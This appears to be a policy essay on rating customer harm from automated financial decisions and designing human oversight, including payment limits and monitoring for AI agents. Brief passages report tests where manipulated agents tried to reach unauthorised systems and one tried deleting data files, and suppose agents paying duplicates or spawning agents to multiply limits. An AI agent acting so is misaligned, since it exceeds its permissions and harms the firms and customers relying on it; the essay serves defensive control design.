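Vulnerability is the hardest of these to judge, because firms often cannot see it. The ICO says in its draft guidance on automated decisions that when a firm makes decisions at scale, similar ones may significantly affect some people and not others. It says the firm should apply the legal safeguards to every decision unless it is confident that it can accurately separate the two groups.

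The draft then gives the example of a bank account that software freezes because of possible fraud. The ICO notes that a freeze affects the customer's finances and may have knock-on effects elsewhere. A two-day freeze would do more harm to a customer whose wages go into the account and whose rent is due the next day than to one with savings at another bank.

Suppose a bank wrongly freezes 2,000 accounts a month, and 200 of the customers have no other money. The bank can see wages coming in and rent going out, but not savings held elsewhere. If its screening identifies 70% of the 200, it will treat the other 60 as people who can wait. Under the ICO's rule, all 2,000 would get the safeguards.

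This takes fairly little staff time, because a customer has to ask for some of the safeguards, including human intervention, and many of the 1,800 with other money will never call. Applying the same logic to referral would take much more, since someone would have to review every proposed freeze. The bank could instead reduce the harm, for instance by holding the suspicious payment and leaving the rest of the account working, which would justify a lower rating and fewer referrals.

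Read literally, the rule could make every decision significant, because among a million customers there is probably someone for whom a £15 mistake means a missed meal. The draft sets no minimum proportion of customers who must be badly affected before the rule applies. A firm could reasonably require some evidence, such as complaints or referrals from debt advisers, that a decision seriously harms a recognisable group.

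### Five decisions rated

The ratings below follow the procedure above. The claim is for the £1,400 repair to the parked car described earlier, and the premium rises from £500 to £560 because the insurer has recorded someone else's accident against the customer.

| Decision | Loss if it is wrong | Can the firm undo it? | When the error surfaces | Customer impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claim paid | The payment falls short of the repair bill | Yes, with a second payment | When the garage sends its bill | Low |
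| Credit card refused | She goes without the card or pays more elsewhere | Mostly, by approving it late | She sees the refusal at once, and the mistake if the reasons are clear | Medium |
| Bank account frozen | She may be unable to buy food or pay rent | Only partly, because missed payments have their own consequences | Within hours | High |
| Life cover refused | Her family has no protection if she dies | Not after her death | Perhaps never | High |
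| Premium raised at renewal | £60 a year | Yes, with a refund | Perhaps never | Medium |

Two of these ratings depend on the adjustments. The premium's rating starts at low, since most customers can absorb £60, and moves up because the customer could overpay for years without noticing. The frozen account would be rated low or medium for someone with money elsewhere, but it is rated high because the bank can't tell which customers have other money.

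A change in the facts can change a rating. If an insurer overpaid a claim, the customer would lose nothing unless the insurer later asked for the money back. An increase in a motor premium should be rated high if it would force a home carer to stop driving, because she could lose her job.

### Whose loss the official texts count

Under the ICO's draft, the significance of a decision depends on how far it affects a person's finances, job, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour or choices. Effects on finances include access to a bank account and being given or refused insurance, while effects on choices include dynamic pricing. At least three of the five decisions in the table, and possibly the premium increase, could therefore count as significant. The list helps a firm notice harm, but it does not rank one significant decision above another.

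The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026), issued in July, does have levels. Its "materiality ladder" rates each use of AI as low, medium or higher impact, using eight factors:

- customer impact
- regulatory reporting
- financial crime
- data sensitivity
- autonomy
- complexity
- reversibility
- reliance on outside suppliers

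Reversibility, for example, ranges from "easy to correct or stop" to "difficult to unwind quickly". The ladder's suggested controls for a low-impact use are an entry in the firm's AI register, a named owner and basic checks. For the highest-impact uses, they are senior approval, independent validation or challenge, and a fallback or manual override.

The commission says the ladder is not a checklist, and it gives no formula for combining the factors. A tool could therefore reach the top level because the firm depends heavily on the tool's supplier, even if the tool barely affects customers. That makes sense for choosing the system's overall controls but is less useful for choosing which cases need a person.

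The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) also considers harm to customers and harm to the firm together. Its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*, published on 6 August 2025, covers insurance systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, such as those for motor pricing and claims handling. The Opinion is addressed to national supervisors, but ICISA's *Understanding the Implications of Europe’s Latest AI Regulatory Guidance* advises insurers to read it carefully because it will probably influence what supervisors expect.

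According to William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems*, under the Opinion, insurers should assess each system's impact and choose controls in proportion to it. The criteria include the scale and sensitivity of the data, the number of customers (including vulnerable ones), the system's autonomy and whether consumers interact with it. Insurers must also consider their own finances, legal obligations, reputation and ability to keep operating. Another criterion, whether the insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion, is especially useful for rating customer impact. An overpriced quote can do more harm for motor cover than for phone insurance, because a driver can't legally drive without motor cover.

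US bank guidance gives much more weight to the bank's own position. The Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with two other regulators on 17 April 2026. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and could be the size of the loan portfolio it affects. The guidance generally treats models whose purpose is to help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk as riskier than others.

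In *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the consultancy CRA points out that the previous guidance also mentioned reputational damage. CRA still advises banks to count non-financial consequences, partly because a failure in fair lending can become a legal and then a financial problem. This gives a bank a reason to consider harm to customers only when that harm could also cost the bank money.

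The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together US state regulators, is drafting a questionnaire for examiners to use when asking insurers about AI. An earlier draft, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has separate columns for the number of models with "direct consumer impact" and the number with "material financial impact". Other firms would do well to copy this, because a combined count would not show how many models have each kind of impact.

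Singapore's guidelines are harder to rely on. CRA describes the Monetary Authority of Singapore's approach as built on inventories of AI systems, assessments of materiality, fairness and explainability, citing a 2024 information paper. In November 2025, the authority proposed formal guidelines on AI risk management. Institutions would assess the impact and complexity of each use of AI and how far they rely on it. Proposals can change after consultation, so a firm should confirm the guidelines' current status with the authority before adopting their wording.

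| Text | What it rates | Whose loss counts | Numerical cut-off for customer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO draft | A decision | The customer's | None |
| Jersey Financial Services Commission | A use of AI | The customer's and the firm's | None |
| EIOPA Opinion | An AI system | The customer's and the insurer's | None in the criteria above |
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | A model | Mainly the bank's | None |
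| NAIC earlier draft | AI systems and models | Both, in separate columns | None |

Some of these texts contain or call for numbers, but those numbers don't measure harm to the customer. SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the NAIC's earlier draft, "materiality" is the dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances, and either the regulator or the insurer sets that amount. DLA Piper (2025) reports that some respondents asked EIOPA for more detailed impact criteria, but that EIOPA kept its proportionate, risk-based approach.

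A universal figure would be a poor measure of harm, because losing £500 can be a catastrophe for one customer and a nuisance for another. But raters in the same firm need to agree on what "medium" harm means, so the firm should write its own definitions, with examples.

### Where the frameworks disagree

The most important disagreement is over whether human review lowers a system's rating. Suppose software recommends refusals of life cover and an underwriter reviews each one. The Jersey ladder lists direct customer impact "with meaningful human review" as a feature of the medium level. Without the review, the same system would probably be in the top level. In its earlier draft, the NAIC counts a model as having direct consumer impact whether it decides alone or advises a person, and asks insurers to rate risk before considering controls.

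The NAIC's order is better for deciding where to put reviewers. If a firm lowers the rating because an underwriter checks the refusals, it may later use the lower rating to justify removing the underwriter. The Jersey approach is suited to describing how much risk remains once the controls are in place. A firm can record both ratings, as long as it uses the one before controls to choose referrals. But it shouldn't borrow the NAIC's definition of "inherent risk", because that covers economic loss and inaccurate financial reporting and does not mention the customer.

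The Jersey ladder and SR 26-2 can also rank the same system differently. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to sort letters from 400 car-finance customers by urgency. The portfolio is small, and the bank doesn't use the model to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk, so under SR 26-2 it could call the model immaterial and only monitor it. But suppose a customer who has lost her job writes to ask for a payment holiday, the model puts her letter at the bottom of the pile, and the bank repossesses her car before anyone reads it. That potential effect on customers should put the system at medium or higher on the Jersey ladder.

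The texts also differ in which technologies they exclude. SR 26-2 excludes simple rules as well as generative AI and AI agents, although it still expects banks to control them. The Jersey definition of AI excludes routine actuarial practice. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), the latest NAIC draft lets regulators exclude generalised linear models, the standard formulas that insurers use to combine factors such as age and postcode into a price. These exclusions limit paperwork, but a frozen account does the customer the same harm whether a neural network or a fixed rule froze it. A firm should therefore list and rate all its decisions before asking which technology produces each one.

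### Whether firms will underrate harm

Critics can object that a firm shouldn't rate its own decisions. A high rating brings approvals, testing and delay, so a manager who wants to launch a product has a reason to choose a low one. The firm also sees its own losses more clearly than its customers', since wrongful refusals rarely show up in its records.

Official texts give firms considerable room in how they rate their own models. SR 26-2 lets banks decide which models are immaterial, and the NAIC's earlier draft lets insurers set the criteria for a high-risk model. Focusing on a firm's size can also understate harm. The Actuarial Association of Europe gave the example of a small insurer whose claims system could seriously affect policyholders' lives. Its *AAE Note on EIOPA’s Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) again called for controls to reflect customer impact as well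 as the insurer's size and complexity.

BETTER FINANCE, which represents people who use financial services, warned that seemingly trivial internal uses of AI can disrupt services to customers. The letter-sorting model is an example of such a use. BETTER FINANCE wanted insurers to document a proper assessment before calling a system low risk.

This argument is based on incentives, so we can't tell from it how often firms underrate harm or by how much. Firms also know things that regulators don't, such as how long it takes to restore a frozen account. Heavy paperwork has drawbacks too. Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade body, questioned the claim in EIOPA's draft that it added no new requirements, and pointed to the draft's examples of records and documentation.

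It seems reasonable to let firms rate their own decisions but make low ratings harder to obtain. Every decision could start at medium, and lowering the rating should require written evidence and approval from someone outside the product team. Once a year, the firm can compare its ratings with upheld complaints and compensation payments. If "low impact" decisions keep producing large payments, their ratings are too low. Customers who never notice an error won't complain, so the firm should also trace a sample of known mistakes and find out what happened to the customers affected.

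### Harmful decisions that are lawful

Insurers have the opposite worry, that regulators will treat ordinary business as harm. The NAIC's earlier draft defined an "adverse consumer outcome" as an AI decision that hurts a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. Legal 500 reports that version 7.0, circulated after more than 20 comment letters, instead uses "adverse consumer impact", which doesn't require a violation. Insurers fear that this could cover lawful premium increases and refusals to renew a policy. The working group planned to present the draft for adoption at a meeting on 14–17 November 2026.

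Requiring a violation doesn't work for deciding which cases a person should check, because the firm has to choose those cases before it knows which decisions are wrong. It would also miss serious mistakes, since an insurer that refuses life cover because of another patient's diagnosis may have broken no insurance rule. The requirement would make sense if the regulator were deciding whether to punish an insurer.

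The insurers have a point about volume, because the serious cases will be hard to find if an examiner's list of adverse impacts includes every premium increase. When repair costs rise, most motor premiums may rise with them, and many of those increases will be accurate. Actuaries consider it fair to charge equal premiums for equal risks, even though the higher price hurts the person who pays it.

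Grading the harm would deal with this better than requiring a violation. The NAIC's Model Bulletin on AI refers to the "degree of potential harm" to consumers, which the software vendor Lumenova AI (2026) paraphrases as the severity of the economic impact a consumer might experience. But a staff summary of revisions to the questionnaire, NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, lists that definition among the deletions. With a graded definition, an insurer could rate the £60 increase medium and a £600 increase on compulsory motor cover high, and neither rating would imply that it had done anything wrong.

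## Choosing the point at which a person acts

Once a firm has rated how much a wrong decision could hurt the customer, it has to choose when a person steps in. A person can set limits months beforehand, approve each outcome before it takes effect, stop the software while it is running, or hear an appeal afterwards. The FSB's June draft describes six common forms of human oversight, which firms can combine.

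The FSB's final report of 15 October 2026 keeps human oversight among its twelve recommended practices. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), supervision should be proportionate to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each use. The practices are voluntary, so a firm that chooses weak oversight breaks no FSB rule, though it may break one of the laws described earlier.

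### Six forms of oversight

In the most familiar form, "human-in-the-loop", a person approves every decision. The FSB suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving a health insurance claim. If software proposes to reject a claim for a nose operation as cosmetic, an assessor who opens the surgeon's letter may find that the patient broke his nose in a fall. She can catch that error because the evidence is in the file. But if the software rejects 9% of such claims from one hospital and 3% from the others, she probably won't notice, since she sees one claim at a time. She will also miss a mistake in records she has no reason to doubt.

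The amount of human oversight depends on which decision the person approves. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* places the bank whose analysts approve every new fraud rule under the most hands-on of the six forms. But the process is not hands-on for a cardholder, because nobody looks at her payment before the rule blocks it.

A firm can instead have people intervene periodically or only when something prompts them, such as a low confidence score. The FSB calls this "human-on-the-loop". An insurer might refer a damage photograph to an engineer when its repair-cost model gives an uncertain estimate. This deals with blurred pictures and unusual cars, but a sharp photograph of the wrong car could produce a confident estimate and get no human review. The FSB's example is a chatbot that alerts staff when customers sound frustrated or it receives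 more requests than it can handle. A customer who calmly accepts a wrong answer would trigger neither alert.

Under "human-in-command", senior staff set the limits within which the system may act alone. A lender's credit committee might let software approve car loans of up to £15,000 and cap automatic lending through any one broker at £500,000 a week. If a broker starts sending in forged payslips, the cap limits the loss even though nobody foresaw the fraud. But these limits don't help an honest applicant whom the software wrongly refuses, because the refusal doesn't breach them.

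A stop switch, or "kill switch", lets someone halt the system or hand its work back to staff in stages. Firms can shut down algorithmic trading completely. The car lender could stop automatic approvals for the dishonest broker and leave the others running. This prevents further bad loans but does not recover the money already lent, and somebody has to notice the problem first. A renewal model that overcharges people by £60 a year may never prompt anyone to stop it. Stopping can also hurt customers if no one at the firm still knows how to pay claims by hand.

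Many firms report having such controls. The safeguards in a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance and the consultancy EY include kill switches, softer blocks, backup systems and alerts, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. The article cautions that having a person in the loop will not fix a badly designed system.

AI can also help people monitor other AI, which the FSB calls "AI-in-the-loop". Software checks the results and alerts staff when something looks wrong. It could catch the hospital with three times as many rejections, which the assessor reading single claims would miss. It won't catch a problem it wasn't set up to measure, and it may share the faults of the system it monitors if both use the same model or data. Certavixx Technologies argued in its reply to the FSB that the monitoring layer must be structurally independent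 and subject to governance. This seems right, though Certavixx has a commercial interest in the subject. In its draft, the FSB also suggests assigning the monitoring to staff who did not help design or develop the system.

The last form is appeal, or "contestability". The FSB's example is a customer who challenges a loan refusal because she suspects bias. Appeals catch errors that customers can recognise and care enough to dispute, so they rarely catch errors that give customers what they asked for, such as approval for a loan they can't afford.

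An appeal also needs a remedy. Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the draft treated oversight entirely as an internal control and did not say what happens to a consumer's payment rights after an agent acts. Even with better monitoring, a customer whose money an agent sends to a stranger still needs to know who will refund it.

Because the gaps differ, a firm can use one form to cover another's. For the five decisions rated in the previous section, a reasonable combination might look like this, where the law allows the automation:

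| Decision | Customer impact | Before the outcome takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claim paid | Low | Software pays within limits that managers set | Appeal, and checks on a sample |
| Credit card refused | Medium | An underwriter reviews uncertain cases | Appeal, with reasons that help the customer use it |
| Bank account frozen | High | Software holds the suspicious payment, and a person decides whether to freeze the account | A phone line whose staff can lift the freeze |
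| Life cover refused | High | An underwriter approves every refusal | Appeal, and AI alerts about patterns across refusals |
| Premium raised at renewal | Medium | Managers cap the size of automatic increases | AI alerts, because customers may never notice the error |

### What the FSB changed for AI agents

Agents make it harder to choose the point at which a person acts, because they act as well as recommend. The June draft suggested prohibiting some actions and requiring human approval for others. The final report emphasises approval more, through the risk-based triggers mentioned earlier. CNA reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents partly because of feedback on the draft and growing interest from financial institutions.

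The trigger for involving a person should not depend on the agent's judgement. The rule "Ask a colleague if a payment seems risky" can fail because an agent that misunderstands a payment may not recognise the risk. "Ask before paying any account added in the last 30 days" is better because ordinary software can check when the account was added.

The FSB also withdrew its draft's suggestion that, as firms used more agents, they could adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final report instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It adds that agents' actions and capabilities "can also change over time", especially if the agents receive new tools or prompts, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

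Comparing an agent to an employee could have led to bad limits on what the agent may do alone. A manager who has watched a claims handler work carefully for a year may sensibly raise the amount the handler can approve alone. A year of good work by an agent is weaker evidence if the firm has since connected it to a new payment system or rewritten its instructions. A handler told to clear the backlog of unpaid invoices by Friday also knows not to pay the duplicates, but an agent might pay them because that clears the backlog too.

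### Limits on a payment agent

An approval point is a kind of referral in which an agent cannot take a step until a person agrees. For agents that handle money, the FSB's draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value. A firm also needs cumulative limits, which that passage does not mention.

Take an insurer that lets an agent pay settled motor claims. The agent can pay up to £5,000 at a time and up to £20,000 a day without asking. If *x* is the next payment and *S* is what the agent has already paid alone that day, the payment can go out without approval only if:

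*x* ≤ 5,000 and *S* + *x* ≤ 20,000

Anything else waits for a claims handler. The two limits deal with different problems, and some problems get past both:

| What the agent does | £5,000 transaction limit | £20,000 daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pays one bill of £7,500 | Stops it | Misses it |
| Pays six garages £4,000 each | Misses all six | Stops the sixth |
| Splits a £12,000 bill into three payments of £4,000 | Misses it | Misses it |
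| Pays £3,000 into a fraudster's account | Misses it | Misses it |
| Makes 20 wrong payments of £950 every day | Misses them | Misses them |
| Never pays a valid claim for £900 | Misses it | Misses it |

To catch the split bill, the insurer also needs a limit on the total paid to each payee. If no garage can receive more than £5,000 in 30 days without approval, the second payment of £4,000 goes to a handler. The limit should apply across all accounts with the same owner, or a garage could avoid it by giving the agent three account numbers.

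It is safer to apply the daily limit to the previous 24 hours than to the calendar day. Otherwise, an agent could pay £20,000 at 11.50 pm and another £20,000 twenty minutes later. The limit should also apply to all the insurer's agents together, because five agents with separate £20,000 limits could pay out £100,000 a day, and an agent that can start other agents could multiply its own limit.

Small daily errors are harder, because they never reach the limit. The most that can leave without approval is roughly:

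number of agents with separate limits × daily limit × days until someone notices

If one agent makes wrong payments up to its daily limit of £20,000 and the insurer checks its accounts weekly, the insurer could lose £140,000 between checks. An insurer willing to risk no more than £60,000 could check every three days, or keep the weekly check and cut the daily limit to about £8,500.

These limits on value protect the insurer from paying too much, but a customer may be hurt when it pays too little or nothing. The limits don't help a driver whose £900 claim the agent never pays. To protect her, the insurer needs a different trigger, such as a rule that every claim unpaid after ten days goes to a handler.

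A daily limit can also cause trouble when the agent is working properly. After a hailstorm, valid claims might use up the £20,000 by mid-morning, and every later payment would go to a handler, even £60 for a chipped windscreen. With 150 payments in her queue, she may start approving them in bulk and let a fraudulent one through. A manager could raise the limit for a fixed number of days after the storm without changing the rules on new payees.

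### Prohibited actions, dual approval and silence

Preventing the £3,000 payment to a fraudster requires a rule about where money can go. The insurer could prohibit the agent from adding payees or changing bank details, leaving both to staff. It should also prohibit the agent from raising its own limits or altering the record of its payments.

An instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough to enforce this. DIGIT, drawing on the final report, describes a life insurer's tests in which people could manipulate agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The payment system itself should therefore reject prohibited actions. The FSB's draft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and, where appropriate, keeping them away from payment systems, so that the agent prepares a payment and a person executes it. It also recommends giving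 each agent its own identifier and keeping an audit trail, which would let the insurer find out which agent paid the fraudster and what else it paid.

Some payments should have two approvers, especially large ones that the bank can't recall. If each approver misses 20% of bad payments, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4% (20% × 20%). If the second approver simply trusts the first, the figure stays at 20%, even though the firm is paying two people. The firm can make their checks more independent by giving them different work. For example, one might compare the invoice with the claim while the other calls the garage on a number already on file. A second agent should not count as the second approver, particularly if it runs on the same model.

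The firm also has to decide what happens when no one answers a request for approval. If an agent asks to make a £9,000 payment at 5.40 on a Friday afternoon and gets no reply, the payment should wait until someone approves it. The request should pass to a second person after a set time, and the agent should not be able to avoid the delay by splitting the payment into smaller ones.

Waiting is not always the safe default, though. A family whose house has just burned down needs somewhere to sleep that night. The insurer could let the agent pay for a hotel up to a small limit and hold the rest of the claim until Monday. In general, the default should be the outcome that the firm can most easily correct later. That means paying for the family's hotel and, usually, holding a doubtful transfer to a new account.

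### US banks set their own limits

SR 26-2 gives US banks little help with these details because it excludes generative AI and AI agents, so banks have to design their own controls for them. If an agent collects an applicant's documents, runs a conventional credit-scoring model and then pays out the loan, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. A bank that validates only what SR 26-2 covers might never test whether the agent can pay the wrong account.

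The FSB's report doesn't supply the missing numbers, and the industry doesn't want it to. GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial markets, asked for principles applied in proportion to risk and said that the FSB's practices and case studies should not become prescriptive. That is reasonable for monetary thresholds, since a £5,000 payment is trivial for a commercial insurer and large for a pet insurer. But someone at each firm then has to write the number down and be able to defend it.

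### Whether people can keep up

The main objection to approval points is that people are too slow. The FSB's draft warned that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them, according to The Asian Banker. If 50 agents each do 200 tasks a day, with 300 steps in each task, they take 3 million steps a day. Checking each step for ten seconds would take more than 8,000 hours a day, which is the work of about 1,200 people working seven hours each. Even that many people might intervene too late. According to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the draft also warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" and that staff may be unaware of an agent's actions or unable to intervene quickly.

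On this view, people should set the limits and other software should monitor each step. The FSB leans towards this approach for AI agents. In The Asian Banker's reading, the FSB's draft favours having people control the limits because reviewing decisions one by one does not scale, and the FSB expects more AI-supported monitoring as the number of agents grows. The draft still leaves ultimate accountability with the firm and its people, even when machines do most of the monitoring.

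The arithmetic is convincing for individual steps, but a firm rarely needs a person to approve those. The same 50 agents complete 10,000 tasks a day. If one task in a hundred ends in an action the firm can't easily reverse, such as a large transfer or a refusal of life cover, people have 100 actions to approve each day. At six minutes each, that takes ten hours, which is work for two people. An early mistake can still mislead an approver who sees only the agent's summary, so she needs the original documents too.

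The firm decides how soon an outcome takes effect, so the objection is also wrong that the agent's speed is fixed. A refusal of life cover does not have to take effect within two seconds. Most applicants would probably accept a day's wait if it let an underwriter discover that the diagnosis belongs to another patient. Slower action is a legitimate choice when the harm would be irreversible, though the firm gives up some convenience and perhaps some customers. It also has to pay for reviewers to examine each case, since approving everything after a day would only add delay.

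Delay is much harder to defend when it causes the harm. A fraudster who has taken over a customer's account can empty it in minutes, before an analyst has opened the case. Software can hold the suspicious payment at once, and an analyst can decide within the hour whether to freeze the whole account. This only works if an analyst is on duty at all hours, because a payment held at three in the morning might be a stranded customer's hotel bill.

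## Measuring how uncertain the system is about a case

To refer uncertain claims to a person, an insurer first needs to define uncertainty as a number that software can calculate for each claim. There are several ways to do this, and the same case can look certain on one measure and doubtful on another, as with the sharp photograph of the wrong car in the previous section.

### A probability near the decision line

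The simplest measure is the distance between a model's probability and the point where the decision changes. If a bank lends to applicants with up to an 8% probability of default, an applicant at 7.5% is a close call and one at 1% is not. How close to that point a case must be before the system refers it to a person depends on the costs covered in the next section.

This measure only works if the probabilities have good calibration, meaning that about 6% of the borrowers who score 6% go on to default. To check, the bank takes old loans that it did not use to build the model, groups them by predicted probability and counts the defaults. Here are illustrative results for 10,000 loans from the electrician's bank, whose referral band runs from 4% to 9%:

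| Predicted probability | Loans | Average prediction | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 4,000 | 1.0% | 40 | 42 | 1.05% |
| 2% to 4% | 3,000 | 3.0% | 90 | 96 | 3.2% |
| 4% to 7% | 2,000 | 5.5% | 110 | 180 | 9.0% |
| 7% to 9% | 1,000 | 8.0% | 80 | 130 | 13.0% |

The model's predictions are accurate when they are below 4%. In the second row, chance alone would usually produce between about 71 and 109 defaults, so 96 is no cause for concern. In the third row, chance would rarely produce more than 130, and the bank had 180. The electrician's predicted risk is 6%, but his group actually defaults at about 9%, which is above the 8% line.

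Analysts often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between the predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of loans in each row:

(0.4 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 3.5) + (0.1 × 5.0) = 1.28 percentage points

The average looks excellent, but all the difficult decisions fall in the two rows where the gap is 3.5 or 5 points. A bank should therefore check calibration near its thresholds before the average.

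The table also leaves out everyone the bank refused, so between 4% and 9% it covers only the applicants an underwriter approved. If she refused the riskiest applicants, the predictions for everyone in that range were even more optimistic than the table suggests.

Recalibration can correct the probabilities with a formula that turns, say, a raw 6% into 9%. *CredWise* (2026), a framework for assessing credit risk, used one to cut the expected calibration error on its 2018 test data from 28.6 to 5.9 percentage points without changing the order of the applicants. The remaining error is wider than the whole referral band in the example above.

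A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. *CredWise* reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. Recalibration improved the score from 0.2157 to 0.1273. But 15.75% of the borrowers defaulted, and giving every borrower that same probability would have scored 0.1327, so the recalibrated model was only about 4% better.

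It is worth finding out why the gap opened before applying a correction. One possible cause is a change in the overall default rate, and *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tests whether such a change fits the pattern of errors.

Even an accurate probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Two applicants can both score 2%, one after twenty years of repayments and the other after three months, and a system using this measure would refer neither to an underwriter. It would, however, refer borderline cases where the remaining uncertainty is due to chance and an underwriter has nothing more to find out.

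### Disagreement among several models

To find weakly supported estimates, a bank can build several models from the same past loans, varying the method or the sample, then keep those that perform about equally well and compare their predictions for each applicant. Suppose five models give the electrician 4%, 5%, 6%, 9% and 11%. If the cutoff is 8%, his result depends on which model the bank happened to install, so the bank has good reason to refer him. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) measures this range for each person and suggests that users could decline to rely on a prediction when the models conflict.

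Conflicts between similarly accurate models can be very common. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) compared models that performed within 1% of the best one on data about violent reoffending. Some of these models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of the African-Americans in the data and 37.2% of the Caucasians. If lending data behaved similarly, a rule that referred every conflict to human reviewers would overwhelm them and delay decisions for one group much more than for another.

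However, that measure counts a conflict even if only one model disagrees with hundreds of others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), also on reoffending, concludes that the problem may be far less severe than such worst-case figures suggest, because most of the models' predictions can still overlap. A bank would do better to refer people for human review when a substantial share of its models disagree about them.

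Models can also share a mistake. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) put nine questions about an insurance policy to several language models, ten times each. Five models from different companies answered seven of the nine correctly (78%) in every trial, and always failed the same two. Among other errors, they missed that punching someone in the face is not an accidental injury. An insurer that treated agreement as certainty would have accepted both wrong answers. The test was tiny and the models date from 2024, but newer models trained on much the same text could plausibly share mistakes too.

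Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested three models on which life insurance contracts applied to a question about a policy loan. ChatGPT marked nearly all of them as covered, while Gemini marked most as denied. An insurer that ran both models would have had a clear reason to refer the question to a person.

### A range for the cost of a claim

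For a claim, the insurer often needs to know how far an estimate of the cost might be wrong. Conformal prediction answers this from the model's past errors, whatever kind of model it is:

1. The insurer takes 999 settled claims that it did not use to build the model, and runs the model on each of them.
2. It works out how far each estimate was from the final cost, ignoring whether the estimate was too high or too low, and sorts the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
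3. For 90% coverage, meaning that nine ranges in ten should contain the true cost, it takes the 900th smallest error. Suppose this is £420.
4. The model estimates a new claim at £1,900. Adding and subtracting £420 gives a range of £1,480 to £2,320.
5. The insurer's limit for automatic payment is £2,000. The range crosses it, so the software refers the claim.

The insurer takes the 900th error because adding the new claim's error to the sorted list would make 1,000. If the new claim resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being no larger than £420. *Conformal prediction for frequency-severity modeling* (Graziadei, Marques and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule. With *n* past claims and a permitted failure rate of α, the insurer takes the error at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.

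The 90% figure depends on new claims resembling the old ones. If garages have since raised their prices, or the insurer has started covering vans, the old errors may be smaller than the new ones, and the figure may no longer hold.

The 90% is also an average over all claims, and isn't guaranteed for any particular customer or group. Suppose that of 1,000 claims, 900 involve ordinary cars and 100 involve classic cars. If the ranges contain the true cost for 95% of the ordinary cars (855 claims) and 45% of the classic cars (45 claims), they are right for 900 claims, or 90% overall, but miss the true cost for more than half of the classic cars.

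Real data can make average coverage even less informative. Graziadei and colleagues tested the method on 163,212 Belgian motor liability policies from 1997, aiming for 90% coverage, and got 89.7% with one type of model and 89.9% with another. But about 88.8% of the policyholders made no claim. Ranges that included zero would have covered all of those policies and almost reached the target, even if they didn't contain the cost of any actual claim. An insurer should therefore measure coverage separately for different types of claim and for any group of customers it has reason to worry about.

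Another weakness of the simple version above is that it gives every claim the same margin of £420. This only lowers the payment limit from £2,000 to £1,580, because any estimate between those figures has a range that reaches the limit. The margin has to vary to single out doubtful claims. Graziadei and colleagues use a second model to predict how large the error is likely to be, and scale the margin to match. A dented bumper estimated at £1,700 might then get a margin of £150 and an automatic payment, while a flooded car estimated at £1,500 might get a margin of £900 and go to an engineer.

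The quality of the cost model still affects how wide the ranges are. On the Belgian data, the average range was €2,902 wide with the weaker model and €1,334 with the better one, at almost the same coverage. Wider ranges cross the payment limit more often, so an insurer with a poor model refers more cases.

### Missing and contradictory documents

Ordinary software can find some reasons for doubt in the file before any model runs. It can check that every required document has arrived, and that the net amount and the tax on an invoice add up to the total. These checks are easy to run, and they show what a reviewer should ask for. They can't detect a forged set of papers that is complete and consistent.

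They also depend on an accurate reading of the documents, and AI can remove a contradiction while reading. A cheque states its amount in figures and again in words, and a mismatch can be a sign of fraud. *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026) tested two 2025 models on 243 cheques for which the recorded amounts differed or one was blank. When asked for both amounts with the figures blacked out, GPT-4.1 returned two matching amounts for 73.7% of the cheques and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for 49.0%, so a later check for mismatches would have found nothing wrong with these. The models' stated confidence could also stay high when the amounts matched, so it was no help. The matches do not prove that a model copied one amount from the other, but a bank could guard against copying by having separate steps read the figures and the words from cropped images.

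Contradictions are harder to find when the conflicting passages are far apart in a long document. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes a test that a firm could adapt. It uses four long documents, including a fund prospectus, with sixteen planted contradictions that a reader can find only by comparing two distant sections. The test also uses clean copies of the same documents to measure false alarms. These matter because a check that flags every file can't help a firm choose which cases to refer to a person.

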